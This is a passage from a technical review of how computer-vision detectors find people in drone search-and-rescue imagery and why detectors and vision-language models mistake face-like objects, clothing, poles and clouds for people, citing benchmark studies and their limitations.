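The two results can both be true because the models had different training and different tasks. About half of CODrone's pictures were taken from directly above, so its detectors trained on thousands of examples of that view. The vision-language models had no additional training on the benchmark, and overhead views are uncommon in ordinary photographs. The detectors also had only to find a car and label it "car". To name the make, the vision-language models needed details such as the grille and the badge, which an overhead camera can't record. They received a cropped picture of each vehicle for this task, so the clearer separation between objects in overhead views didn't help them.

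Neither study shows how pitch affects the detection of people. Zhou and colleagues tested only vehicles, and Ye and colleagues averaged their results over 12 kinds of object, including people. Results for vehicles may not apply to people, because an overhead view shows the largest surface of a car but only the head and shoulders of a standing person.

### Three datasets for search and rescue

HERIDAL is the most common test for detectors that look for missing people. According to *Rethinking Drone-Based Search and Rescue with Aerial Person Detection*, the dataset has 1,546 training pictures and 101 test pictures of wilderness in Croatia and Bosnia and Herzegovina, with 3,229 labelled people. Drones took the pictures from 40 to 65 metres up with the camera pointing straight down. The dataset's creators chose the scenes with the help of a Croatian rescue team and statistics on lost people.

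In HERIDAL's images, one pixel covers about 2 centimetres, and a person measures about 60 by 60 pixels on average. At that resolution, the box used earlier to represent a standing person would measure 15 by 25 pixels from directly overhead. Many of the people in HERIDAL are therefore probably lying, sitting or near the edge of the picture, where they appear at an angle. A good score on HERIDAL may be weak evidence that a model can detect a hiker standing directly below the drone.

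Scores on HERIDAL also depend on what counts as a correct detection. The usual rule requires an overlap of at least 0.5 between the reported box and the true one. *Rethinking Drone-Based Search and Rescue with Aerial Person Detection* proposes requiring only 0.0025, because a ground team needs only an approximate position. A single large box around five people then counts as five correct detections instead of one false positive and five missed people.

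SARD consists of frames from drone videos in which actors play injured or lost people. The drones flew lower than those for HERIDAL, at 5 to 50 metres according to Nguyen and colleagues. WiSARD pairs ordinary and thermal images from wilderness search flights, so researchers can compare the two kinds of camera on the same scene.

### Test pictures that were also training pictures

A detector may score well on test pictures it was trained on without being able to find people in other pictures. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, checked a modified version of HERIDAL hosted on the data repository Zenodo and found that 66 of its 103 test pictures were exact copies of training pictures. Some places also appeared in both the training and test sets under different codes. These findings apply only to that version.

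They removed the copies, merged the duplicate place codes and kept 1,582 pictures from 15 places. They then trained each detector on pictures from some places and tested it on pictures from others. Removing the copies changed their results by less than one percentage point, because their training and test pictures already came from different places. The copies could have a larger effect on results from the published split, but nobody has measured how much larger.

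The pictures in HIT-UAV, a thermal dataset, appear to come from 39 recording sessions, and every session has frames in both the training and the test set. Venkat and Anjali tested a very small detector of their own on the published split, and it found 32.7 per cent of the people. When they kept whole sessions out of training, it found 12.3 per cent. Both figures use a threshold chosen to give 0.1 false positives per picture on separate validation data. They inferred the sessions from frame numbers and chose one setting with the help of some test frames, so they call the comparison exploratory. Still, the gap suggests that mixing frames from one flight across both sets can make a detector look far better than it would be over new ground.

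### The same walker at different sizes

Venkat and Anjali also tested detectors on their own video, taken with the camera pointing down at a person walking on a trail. The standard detector was YOLO11n, a small network suited to cheap computers. They used one version trained on HERIDAL and one trained only on the everyday photographs of MS-COCO. They also varied how much they shrank each video frame before the detector processed it. The table gives the share of frames in which the walker was among the detector's 16 highest-scoring candidates:

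| Training and input | 117.5 m up | 9.3 m up |
|---|---|---|
| HERIDAL, frame shrunk to 640 pixels wide | 1.8% | 69.2% |
| HERIDAL, frame shrunk to 1,280 pixels wide | 89.0% | 17.3% |
| HERIDAL, full-size frame cut into 24 tiles | 91.7% | 3.8% |
| MS-COCO, best of the settings | 15.6% | 88.5% |

The first column gives unusually clear evidence about size because the first three rows use the same video and training pictures, which keeps the camera angle, background and light the same. Shrinking the frame from 3,840 to 640 pixels wide makes the walker six times smaller in each direction, and the detector almost completely stops detecting them.

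At 9.3 metres, however, the detector trained on HERIDAL did best when the frame was smallest and worst at full size, where the walker filled many more pixels than the people in its training pictures. Detection seems to depend on how closely a person's size in pixels matches the training data.

In the last row, which bears on camera angle, a detector trained on everyday photographs had the walker among its top 16 candidates in 88.5 per cent of frames at 9.3 metres, although the camera pointed down. An overhead camera alone therefore doesn't make such a detector miss a person who appears large enough. The evidence is limited to 52 frames of one walker, who wore red on bright gravel and may have been off to one side in some of them. Ranking in the top 16 is also easier than exceeding a threshold that keeps false positives rare.

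### A still person in earth tones

An injured person may lie still in clothes that match the ground. On a second day, Venkat and Anjali filmed someone lying in the open from 117 metres, sitting by a tree from 90 metres, and lying or sitting half under the branches from 60 metres. When the person wore regular clothing, YOLO11n ranked them among its top 16 candidates in 0 to 7.5 per cent of frames, even with the best setting for each clip. Venkat and Anjali's own small detector did so in 0 to 1 per cent.

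With a bright vest, YOLO11n's figures rose to as much as 100 per cent at 90 metres and 95 per cent at 60 metres. At 117 metres, neither detector exceeded 33 per cent. Clothing that stands out from the ground therefore seems to matter a great deal, and the full outline of a person lying in the open didn't make up for its absence. But height, pose and tree cover changed together from clip to clip, and some groups had as few as five frames. Venkat and Anjali say they can't tell which of these factors caused the failures.

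This result suggests that high benchmark scores in general don't guarantee good performance in practice. A detector can find most of the people in HERIDAL and still miss the kind of person a search team is looking for, as happened in the search for Patricia Wu-Murad.

### Thresholds that don't travel

A search team has to choose a confidence threshold before the flight, when it has no labelled pictures of the new area. Venkat and Anjali simulated this with their cleaned version of HERIDAL. They set YOLO11n's threshold to produce a target number of false positives per picture at one place, then used the same threshold at new places.

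With a target of 0.5 false positives per picture, the detector produced 0.87 in one training run and 1.70 in another. With a target of 1, it produced 1.68 and 3.08. These rates are 1.7 to 3.4 times the targets, compared with 3.6 to 4.5 times for the paper's own detector. Both detectors probably exceeded their targets because rocks, bushes and shadows at a new place receive different scores from those at the place where the threshold was set.

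Even a detector that met the target rates would be hard to use in a real search. Every picture in HERIDAL contains at least one person, but most pictures from a real search contain none. If a drone took 1,000 pictures and the missing hiker was in just one, a detector with 0.5 false positives per picture would produce about 500 false positives and at most one correct detection.

### A second model for the best candidates

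A drone can carry only a small computer, and its radio link may be too slow for full-size video. Venkat and Anjali therefore split detection between two models. YOLO11n, standing in for the detector on the drone, picked the 16 highest-scoring places in each picture. A larger model, meant for a computer on the ground, then rescored a small crop of each place. The 16 crops took up 154 kilobytes per picture.

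The second model raised recall from 44.9 to 53.7 per cent at the target of 0.5 false positives per picture. It couldn't find anyone outside the 16 crops, so the gain came from better ranking, which changing the threshold can't provide.

Two comparisons support this explanation. Limiting YOLO11n to 16 candidates without rescoring them barely changed its recall, which fell from 45.1 to 44.9 per cent. A second model, trained for the same time on randomly shuffled labels, reached only 6.6 per cent, so the model trained on unshuffled labels had learned something about people.

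The gain of 8.8 percentage points has a 95 per cent interval from 2.4 to 12.5. About half of the gain came from one of the 15 places, although the interval takes this into account. Venkat and Anjali planned the test in advance but calculated this interval only after seeing the results, and they haven't repeated the experiment.

False positives fell from 0.86 to 0.64 per picture on average, but they fell at only six places and rose at five, so the reduction could be due to chance. At two pictures per second, 0.64 per picture is still 77 false positives a minute, though many of them may be the same rock in successive frames. The second model can't recover people whom the first one ranks too low. The 16 crops included the person in 71 per cent of cases, compared with 81 per cent for all of YOLO11n's candidates.

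### What darkness does

Changing only the light in a picture separates the effect of light from the effects of angle, size and background. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) altered the test pictures of HERIDAL and SARD to imitate smoke, dust, rain, flood water, blur and low light. They trained three detectors on the original pictures, set the detectors' thresholds on unaltered ones and then measured recall.

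On the unaltered test pictures, the detectors found 75 to 79 per cent of the people in HERIDAL and 88 to 89 per cent in SARD. At the darkest setting, which keeps about 4.5 per cent of the light, they found nobody in either dataset. Vinaykumar and Kamasani compare this setting to dim dusk. Average precision, which takes all confidence thresholds into account, was also at or below 1 per cent, so the choice of threshold doesn't explain the failure.

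At a milder setting, with a third of the light left, a lack of information can't fully explain why detectors missed people in the darkened pictures. Faster R-CNN still found 45 per cent of the people in HERIDAL, while RT-DETR, a transformer detector, found none in the same pictures. The explanation is less clear at the darkest setting. Additional training on moderately dark pictures raised recall in SARD from zero to between 6 and 19 per cent, so some information remained, but the detectors still missed most people. The simulation also added noise and a blue tint, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani didn't test these separately from the loss of brightness.

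They also tried one SARD-trained detector on 300 real night pictures from VisDrone. It found 2 of 759 people, and 4 after the additional training. This agrees with the simulation, but VisDrone shows city streets rather than wilderness, and they didn't run the same detector on matching daytime pictures, so some of the failure may have come from the change of scene.

Such misses are hard for a rescue team to notice. In poor conditions, the remaining detections mostly still had accurate boxes, so the output gave little sign that the detector had missed people. A picture with no boxes looks the same whether nobody is there or the detector has stopped working. Bright reflections on water caused false detections, which are easier to see. In SARD, strong glare raised Faster R-CNN's false positives from 33 to 655.

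### Clothes and bags reported as people

Drones can also fly between the trees and photograph people from the side at closer range. The main difficulties there are branches and clutter on the forest floor. In *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that look for whatever the user names in a short text. A search team could type "person", or add belongings that a lost hiker may have left behind.

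The false positives are especially informative. Kim and colleagues had 4,400 forest pictures with no person in them. In 4,220 of these, someone had placed clothes, hats, shoes, gloves or bags on the ground, and the other 180 contained neither people nor belongings. A handheld camera took the pictures at about the height of a low-flying drone. With "person" as the only name and a threshold of 0.25, the detectors reported people as follows:

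| Detector | False reports as supplied | Share on belongings | False reports after forest training | Share on belongings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundingDINO | 3,977 | 74% | 5,172 | 79% |
| OmDet-Turbo | 3,686 | 63% | 3,790 | 72% |
| GLIP | 89,942 | 6% | 27,913 | 18% |
| OWLv2 | 0 | none | 216 | 75% |

A detection counted as being on a belonging if the two boxes overlapped by at least 0.5. Unlike the other models, GLIP reported about 20 people per picture, mostly on bare background. OWLv2's zero doesn't show that it is accurate, because its scores tend to be low. At a threshold of 0.5, the version without forest training also missed every real person in the test set.

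For the other detectors, most false reports came from things that people wear or carry, much like the empty pair of jeans that YOLOv3 often labelled "person". The outline of a body may not have caused these errors, because a jacket on the ground may have no such outline. Jackets and bags usually appear with people in training photographs, so the detectors may have learned to treat them as signs of a person. The shares are also high partly because nearly every test picture contained a belonging.

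Listing the five kinds of belonging alongside "person" in the text reduced false reports of people. The forest-trained GroundingDINO's fell from 5,172 to 301, GLIP's from 27,913 to 3,172, and OmDet-Turbo's from 3,790 to 1,375. GroundingDINO's average precision on real people fell only slightly, from 64.7 to 64.3 per cent.

This looks like the forced choice described earlier, in which a model labels a stump "person" unless "stump" is on the list. Kim and colleagues consider that explanation plausible but unproven. GLIP's false reports fell by about 25,000, but only about 4,000 of that drop came from belongings, so the extra names must also have changed how it scored the background. The forest training may also contribute, because it always used all six names, which made "person" alone an unfamiliar request. OWLv2 scores each name separately, and its results didn't change.

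Even a near-synonym can change a detector's performance. When Kim and colleagues replaced "person" with "hiker" in the full list, the average precision of GLIP as supplied fell from 56.8 to 22.2 per cent. The other three detectors changed by less than two points.

### Combining views before looking for people

A single picture taken above a dense forest may show only a patch of a person's arm and part of a leg between the branches, but pictures taken from other positions show other parts. Airborne optical sectioning therefore merges many pictures into one before running a detector to find people.

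The drone takes thermal pictures from many points above the forest. A program works out the camera's position for each picture, aligns the pictures so that every point on the ground falls in the same place in each one, and then averages them. A person on the ground stays in place and remains visible, while the branches above shift from picture to picture and blur away.

The geometry shows how strong the blurring is. For a camera at height H that moves sideways by a distance d, a branch at height b seems to shift across the ground by:

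d × b ÷ (H − b)

With the drone at 35 metres, a branch at 15 metres shifts across the ground by 15 ÷ (35 − 15), or 0.75 metres, for every metre of flight. Over a 30-metre flight path, the branch smears across 22.5 metres. The person stays sharp but becomes fainter, because the average includes all the pictures in which branches hid them, so the program has to increase the contrast afterwards.

Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber (2020), in *Search and Rescue with Airborne Optical Sectioning*, tested the method in forests near Linz, Austria, with volunteers lying on the ground. Each full scan covered a 30-metre square and took about 10 minutes. They trained a YOLO detector mostly on merged pictures of people in an open meadow, since merging makes a person in a forest look much like one in the open. In the forest tests, the detector found 53 of 57 people and produced two false positives, one on branches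 and one on a dog. Average precision was 92.2 per cent.

A second detector, trained and tested on the single pictures, reached 24.8 per cent. It found about half of the people visible in a typical picture, and three quarters of its detections were wrong. Both sets of pictures showed people lying on the ground in the same forests, seen from above, so the difference comes mainly from the branches. Some of the 57 people appear in repeated scans of the same place, so the test covered fewer than 57 separate situations.

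A later version ran on a small, cheap computer on board the drone. Venkat and Anjali report that in 17 field experiments it found 38 of 42 hidden people with one false alert on flights along planned paths. They consider this the strongest result for finding people under forest canopy.

They also list the conditions it depended on. The drone flew at about 35 metres and only 1 metre per second, the people stayed still, and their bodies were warmer than the surroundings. The program needed an accurate camera position for every picture. Sunlit branches can appear about as warm as a body to a thermal camera, which makes people harder to detect on hot days.

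The flights also covered little ground. Eight of them covered about 6 hectares in all, so a square kilometre would take more than 130 flights at that rate. Venkat and Anjali plan to search large areas quickly with a colour camera first, then send a slow thermal flight only over the places it flags. Their own test with the still person shows that the first flight may not flag the right place.

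## Experiments on shapes that resemble faces and bodies

Detectors reported jackets and bags as people in the forest pictures, but these errors don't show whether looking like a person is enough to cause a false positive, because jackets and bags often appear with people in training photographs. An electrical outlet or a knot in wood is a better test because it can look like a face but has no other connection with people.

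### Five thousand illusory faces

Hamilton, Stent and colleagues gathered 5,000 web pictures of objects that look like faces for *Seeing Faces in Things* (2024). They used CLIP to search LAION-5B, a public index of 5.85 billion captioned images, for phrases such as "pareidolia" and "accidental faces". One annotator then discarded pictures with real human or animal faces, drew a box around each illusory face, and answered questions such as whether the face most resembled a person, an animal, a cartoon or an alien. Hamilton and colleagues checked the answers for mistakes.

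The Faces in Things collection can't show how often ordinary objects look like faces, because its pictures came from a search for images matching descriptions of illusory faces. The annotator also judged only 47 per cent of the faces to be accidental, and a designed face is more like a drawing of a face than like a chance pattern in wood.

The detector in the main experiment was RetinaFace, which had trained on about 12,900 pictures of human faces. Hamilton and colleagues tested two versions, one built on MobileNet, a small network, and one on ResNet-50. They then gave each version further training on different kinds of face. The average precision on illusory faces was:

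| Further training | MobileNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| More human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

Before the further training, the detectors found very few illusory faces. Training on animal faces helped much more than training on human faces with added blur, noise or fog, so variety in faces seems to matter more than variety in picture quality. Hamilton and colleagues estimate that the animal faces closed about half the gap between a detector trained on human faces and one trained on illusory faces. This is right for ResNet-50, but the figure for MobileNet is only 29 per cent.

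They suggest that people see faces in things partly because our ancestors needed to notice animals as well as other people. The experiment is consistent with this idea but provides little evidence about evolution, since it shows only that a detector trained on more kinds of face responds to more face-like objects.

Training on animal faces also doesn't seem to be necessary for networks to mistake objects for faces. In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) retrained only the last layer of five object-recognition networks to tell faces from objects. The networks labelled 13 to 20 per cent of 300 pareidolia pictures as faces, compared with 5 to 7 per cent of ordinary object pictures. The effect persisted when the researchers left animals out of the original training. But the pareidolia pictures came from the photo site Flickr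 and the ordinary ones from a research dataset, so other differences between the two sets may have contributed to the gap.

### The false faces that detectors find

*Understanding Fake Faces* (Natsume, Inoue and colleagues, 2018) compared the errors of people and face detectors. The researchers ran two detectors on 1,313 pictures of face-like objects. The Viola-Jones detector of 2001, which uses hand-designed patterns of light and dark, responded to 1.1 per cent of them, hardly more than the 0.8 per cent for pictures without any face. A neural network responded to 7.1 per cent of the face-like objects and 1.8 per cent of the pictures without a face. Both detectors found about 87 per cent of real faces.

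The researchers also collected more than 100,000 image patches that the two detectors had mistaken for faces. Most of them don't look like faces to people. Classifiers trained to distinguish these patches from other images recognised more than 99 per cent of real faces, although their training set supposedly contained none. Natsume and colleagues conclude that the patches share with real faces some features that people don't notice.

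This evidence is weaker than it appears from the figure. The "other images" were ones that the detectors had rejected, so the classifiers may only have learned to reproduce the detectors' decisions. The researchers also used a program to remove real faces from the collection, and it may have missed some. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that a detector's false positives are the pictures in which a person would see a face.

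### Which textures look most like faces

People see faces in burnt toast more readily than in a blank wall or fine sand. Hamilton and colleagues built two simple mathematical models to explain why.

One of them divides a face into four regions, each of which should contain one particular feature, such as an eye or a mouth. Suppose that each of the four features turns up at random in a texture, λ times per region on average. The probability that a region contains exactly one copy of the right feature is λ × e^(−λ), and the probability that it contains none of a given wrong feature is e^(−λ). With three wrong features to avoid in each of four regions, the probability of a face is:

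(λ × e^(−λ) × e^(−3λ))⁴ = λ⁴ × e^(−16λ)

| λ | Faces per million random textures |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 |
| 0.25 | 72 |
| 1 | 0.1 |

A texture with few features rarely has all four that a face needs, while in a texture with many features, unwanted ones disrupt the pattern. The probability of a face-like pattern is highest when λ is 0.25, or an average of one feature of any kind per region.

The other model compares a random image with a face template at several levels of detail. An image with only coarse detail can never look much like a face, and one with a lot of fine detail is unlikely to, because it would have to match the template in too many ways at once. Both models predict that people see the most faces in textures of medium complexity.

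Hamilton and colleagues showed 14 people noise images at nine levels of detail, from soft blobs to fine grain, and asked them to count the faces. They counted the most faces at a medium level. They didn't rush through the finest images, so they hadn't given up on them. The retrained face detectors and the Viola-Jones detector also reported the most faces at a medium level.

People and detectors are only known to agree on the level of detail, because the researchers didn't check whether both saw faces in the same images. The images were also artificial noise, so the results don't show where bark or weathered rock would fall on the scale.

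### What a label can't show

These experiments measure how often a model responds to a face-like object, but they can't show why. A model that labels a knot in wood "human" may be responding to two dark spots above a line or to the brown colour, or it may tend to answer "human" for any image.

Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, designed a test that separates these explanations. They cut the illusory faces out of the Faces in Things pictures and had six models sort them into five categories: human, animal, cartoon, alien and other. In the main version, the first four categories had descriptions such as "a human face" and "an animal face", and "other" meant "none of the above".

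Three of the six models answer in words: LLaVA-1.5, which has 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM, which have about 2 billion each. Two others are versions of CLIP. The last is a vision transformer (ViT) that uses no text and compares each picture's features with the average features of the other pictures in each category.

The annotator had read 1,114 of the faces as human-like and 3,408 as something else. On those 3,408, the share of "human" answers was:

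| Model | Labelled "human" |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51% |
| CLIP, larger version | 45% |
| CLIP, smaller version | 15% |
| SmolVLM | 5% |
| ViT | 5% |

RetinaFace, by contrast, detected only about 1 per cent of all the illusory faces. YOLOv8 detected a person in 9 per cent of them, but in a smaller comparison it did so just as often for pieces of background, so the face-like patterns probably didn't cause these detections.

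LLaVA-1.5 labelled 45 per cent of the animal-like faces "human". Chen and colleagues suggest that such models treat any face as human by default because most faces in captioned web pictures belong to people. In line with this, the phrase "a face" lies closest to "a human face" in CLIP's text features.

The human readings behind these percentages come from Hamilton and colleagues' single annotator, and another person might have read some of the faces differently. A model's choice of "a human face" for a cartoon-like pattern also doesn't quite amount to identifying a person, because the list of categories didn't include "an object that looks like a face".

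### Three control images

For 400 of the non-human faces, Chen and colleagues made three control images from the same photograph. The background control is a square cut from elsewhere in the picture, with the same light and camera but no face. For the shuffled control, they cut the face into an 8 × 8 grid and rearranged the tiles, which keeps the colours and much of the texture but breaks up the face. The average-colour control is a blank patch in the average colour of the face region.

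They then calculated what they call pareidolic selectivity:

selectivity = share of face-like regions labelled "human" − share of control images labelled "human"

LLaVA-1.5 labelled 59 per cent of the 400 face-like regions "human" and 25 per cent of the shuffled ones, so its selectivity for that control is 34 percentage points. Positive selectivity for all three controls means the "human" answers depend on the face-like arrangement, while a value near zero means the model would answer "human" about as often without it.

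| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled tiles | Average colour | Real faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59% | 12% | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51% | 52% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% | 93% |
| CLIP, smaller version | 19% | 28% | 86% | 31% | 71% |
| CLIP, larger version | 44% | 50% | 87% | 87% | not tested |
| ViT | 5% | 9% | 8% | 0.5% | not tested |

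LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL have similar results in the first column, but for different reasons. LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" less often as less of the face-like pattern remained, which shows that it responds to the pattern. Qwen2-VL labelled background pieces "human" as often as illusory faces, and it labelled every blank patch "human" too.

Chen and colleagues also asked Qwen2-VL to describe 20 of the blank patches in its own words. It described a person every time, such as "a person standing in a room with a white wall". LLaVA-1.5 described walls, and SmolVLM described plain colours. When the researchers gave Qwen2-VL the same questions without any image, it again answered "human" and described the same person. Its answer for blank patches therefore comes from patterns it learned from text.

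Qwen2-VL labelled 59 per cent of the shuffled pictures "human", but when it described 20 of them in its own words, it mostly mentioned mosaics and patterns and referred to a face or person only once. The list of categories probably produced most of those "human" labels.

SmolVLM rarely answered "human", but nearly all of those answers were for intact faces. It could use the label, since it recognised 93 per cent of real faces. ViT's equally rare "human" answers were slightly more common for backgrounds and shuffled tiles than for illusory faces, so they didn't depend on the face-like arrangement.

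### Why CLIP prefers shuffled tiles

The smaller version of CLIP labelled 86 per cent of the shuffled pictures "human" but only 71 per cent of real faces. The edges of the tiles don't explain this, since both versions also labelled at least 84 per cent of heavily blurred faces "human", and blurred faces have no tile edges.

The likely cause is that the model has to pick one of the labels it is given, as with the stump labelled "person". Hardly any picture resembles the words "none of the above", so one of the face labels usually matches better. The smaller version of the model chose "other" for only 0.5 per cent of the 4,536 illusory faces after they were shuffled.

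Chen and colleagues then wrote four descriptions for each category. Those for "other" now named things a picture can contain, such as "a texture or pattern that is not a face". With these descriptions, the smaller version chose "other" for 62 per cent of the shuffled pictures and 98 per cent of the blank ones. On the 400 test pictures, the results were:

| Model and descriptions | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled tiles | Average colour |
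|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller CLIP, one description each | 19% | 28% | 86% | 31% |
| Smaller CLIP, four descriptions each | 36% | 30% | 22% | 0% |
| Larger CLIP, one description each | 44% | 50% | 87% | 87% |
| Larger CLIP, four descriptions each | 36% | 20% | 20% | 0% |

With four descriptions, both versions labelled the illusory faces "human" more often than any of the three controls. This improvement may not be due entirely to the better wording of "other", because the researchers had also rewritten the "human" category to include "two eyes and a mouth forming a face". Even with the new wording, the larger version labelled 58 per cent of the pictures "human" when the researchers scrambled them by a different method, which moves the light and dark patterns to random positions without cutting tiles.

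CLIP has similar trouble with other kinds of resemblance. *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (2025) reports that it often fails to distinguish real objects from look-alikes. Shifting CLIP's features in one direction helped it tell them apart in an image search. The features apparently contain some information about the difference that the usual comparison between picture and text doesn't use well.

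### Three wordings of the same question

Chen and colleagues also changed the question for the models that answer in words. The simplest version listed only the five category names. The main version described the categories as kinds of face. A third version added the hint "This crop may contain a face-like pattern" and widened the human category to include human-like patterns. The shares of "human" answers were:

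| Model and picture | Names only | Kinds of face | Kinds of face with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, face-like region | 11% | 59% | 96% |
| LLaVA-1.5, average colour | 12% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL, face-like region | 9% | 51% | 80% |
| Qwen2-VL, average colour | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| SmolVLM, face-like region | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| SmolVLM, average colour | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-1.5 distinguished illusory faces from all three controls only with the middle wording. With names alone, it answered "human" about as often for blank patches as for faces. With the hint, it answered "human" for nearly everything. The wider category can explain why it answered "human" for more face-like regions, but not why it did so for every blank patch.

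Qwen2-VL's answer for blank patches changed completely when the categories were changed to kinds of face. Given only the category names, without an image, it picked whichever came last in the list. SmolVLM is about the same size, but its answers changed little under any wording, so the number of parameters doesn't explain the difference.

All the models in this experiment are small and older than the leading models of 2026. A larger model may well describe a blank patch as blank. But the test requires only a model's answers, not its weights, so researchers could repeat it on any current model.

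### Training that produces human-like pareidolia

In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) asked what a network has to learn before it responds to illusory faces as people do. They compared networks with magnetic recordings of brain activity from 22 people viewing 32 real faces, 32 illusory faces and 32 similar objects without a face.

About 165 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the brain's response to illusory faces was most similar to its response to real ones. By about 255 milliseconds, it was much closer to the response to ordinary objects. People therefore seem to register a face at first and then quickly process the picture as an object. But the early similarity was weak, and overall the response to illusory faces was closer to the response to objects than to the response to real faces.

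Gupta and Dobs trained five networks of the same design on different tasks. One learned to recognise individual faces, one to name objects, and one to do both. The other two combined one of these tasks with a simpler version of the other, such as naming objects while putting all faces into a single "face" category.

The three networks trained to name objects matched the brain recordings better, with peak correlations of 0.13 to 0.14, compared with 0.07 to 0.08 for the other two. A network trained only to recognise individual faces treated illusory faces much like other objects. This fits Hamilton and colleagues' finding that a detector trained only on human faces responds to few illusory ones.

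Gupta and Dobs covered small areas of each picture and recorded how this changed the classification, to find out which parts mattered. The network trained on both full tasks relied heavily on the "eyes" when it classified an object as a face, scoring 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other four networks scored between 0.42 and 0.52, and they relied on the eyes about as much or more when they classified the picture as an object. Earlier research had found that the eyes matter most to people as well.

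The evidence that both tasks are needed comes mainly from this last result, which is based on only 32 illusory faces. Learning to recognise individuals didn't improve the overall match with the brain recordings. The study measured how networks represent these pictures, so we can't use it to predict how often a photo app would label an outlet as a person.

### Animals in the clouds

Clouds test a looser kind of resemblance, because an animal can have many outlines and poses. In *Diamonds in the Sky*, Horovicz, Hel-Or and Moses (2026) extracted 250 clouds from 50 photographs of the sky. They ran CLIP and OneFormer, a model that outlines and labels the objects in a picture, on every cloud, and neither model detected an animal in any of them.

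In a survey with 304 responses, participants looked at a cloud and chose any animals they saw from a list of nine that included horse, sheep and bear. They chose at least one animal in 46 per cent of the responses. The list may have suggested animals that people wouldn't have thought of otherwise.

Participants also disagreed about what they saw. Horovicz and colleagues calculated how well a program could predict the responses if it already knew the survey results. The best rule, which was to name an animal whenever at least 26 per cent of participants had seen it, had a precision of only 0.42 and a recall of 0.48, so there is often no single human answer for a model to match.

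The share of responses with no animal also fell, from 54 to 42 per cent, after participants watched a hint, a short video in which the cloud changed slightly towards an animal shape and back.

CLIP's answer depends on the list of labels, so the result for CLIP is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that it labels many patterns in objects "human". If "cloud" is on the list, it is usually the best match for a cloud. In Chen and colleagues' main test, four of the five descriptions were kinds of face, and the fifth gave CLIP almost nothing to match.

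### Poles, tree trunks and traffic lights

No experiments on whole bodies have been as careful as those on faces. Most of the evidence comes from pedestrian detectors for cars, but the problem also occurs away from streets. Software labelled rocks and branches as people during a real mountain search, and a police filter flagged dunes as nudity.

Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016) carried out the most detailed early audit in *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*. They examined Checkerboards, which was then the best detector on a standard set of street videos from Los Angeles. With the threshold set to allow one false positive per ten pictures, it made 402 false positives and missed 148 pedestrians. They sorted all of these errors by hand.

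Most of the false positives were on the background, mainly on vertical structures, tree leaves and traffic lights. Others were second boxes around a person the detector had already found, or correct detections counted as false because of errors in the annotations. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a detector should take in more of the area above and below each candidate, because the full height of a pole would help distinguish it from a person.

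Checkerboards combined many simple decision rules about edges and colours rather than using a neural network. A pole has two long vertical edges, much like those of a standing person. When the researchers had a neural network rescore the candidates, background errors fell considerably but remained the main kind of error.

The audit shows where the errors occurred but not what caused them. A traffic light beside a pavement has roughly the outline of a person and stands where people usually stand. To tell whether the outline or the location mattered, researchers would need controls like those of Chen and colleagues, such as the same traffic light with its parts shuffled or a plain box in the same place.

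The revised version of the test also excludes some of the most human-like shapes from scoring. Zhang and colleagues had annotators mark posters and statues of people as areas to ignore, so a detector that reports a statue as a pedestrian loses no points.

### Training on things that aren't people

If a detector mistakes tree trunks for people because it has seen too few labelled as background, training it on more pictures of tree trunks should help. Kozlov and Osokin (2018) tried this in *Development of Real-time ADAS Object Detector for Deployment on CPU*, using a small neural network that detects vehicles and pedestrians for driver-assistance systems. The objects it most confidently mistook for pedestrians were typically poles and tree trunks.

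The training software normally ignored pictures that contained no labelled object, so the network had learned nothing from empty streets. To change this, Kozlov and Osokin collected pictures with poles and trunks but no pedestrians, ran the trained detector on them, and kept those in which it reported a pedestrian with a score above 0.3. This is called hard negative mining, because it selects the negative examples that the model is most likely to get wrong. Nobody had to draw boxes on these pictures by hand, since any person the detector reported in them was an error.

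Adding them increased the training set by about 30 per cent. At first, false positives fell but so did overall accuracy. The researchers fixed this by halving the size of the weight adjustments during training. With one false positive allowed per ten pictures, the detector then missed 14 per cent of pedestrians instead of 24 per cent.

The detector's average precision stayed the same, and Kozlov and Osokin say the method lowered the scores of strong false positives without eliminating them. This still helps because the developer can lower the threshold and find more pedestrians before the poles reappear. The test pictures were private and came from roads, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work for stumps on a hillside.

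Seven years later, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Full-Stage Refined Proposal Algorithm for Suppressing False Positives*, still describe the problem as unsolved. They worked on detectors that first propose many boxes and then classify each one. During training, these detectors treat a box as background if it overlaps too little with the box around a real person, so some "background" examples show parts of people, such as a torso.

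Guo and colleagues used a small classifier to remove these misleading examples from training. They also added two filters for use after training. One discards boxes that the small classifier scores as unlikely to contain a person. The other splits each box down the middle and keeps it only if both halves still score high enough as a person.

This lowered the miss rate (averaged over a range of false-positive rates) by about 0.4 to 3 percentage points, depending on the detector, dataset and filters. On one set of city streets, a small detector's miss rate fell from 71.9 to 68.8 per cent, while its processing time per picture rose from 25 to 48 milliseconds. Cutting boxes down the middle may not help much with tree trunks, because the two halves of a trunk look as similar as those of a standing person. The gains are smaller than Kozlov and Osokin's, but the two studies used different measures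 and pictures.

### Too many people or too few

For faces, Chen and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of what a change of wording would mean in use. Suppose that a photo app examines 100 image patches, of which 10 are real faces and 90 are face-like objects that people wouldn't read as human. The precision of its "human" labels would be:

| Model | Names only | Kinds of face | Kinds of face with hint |
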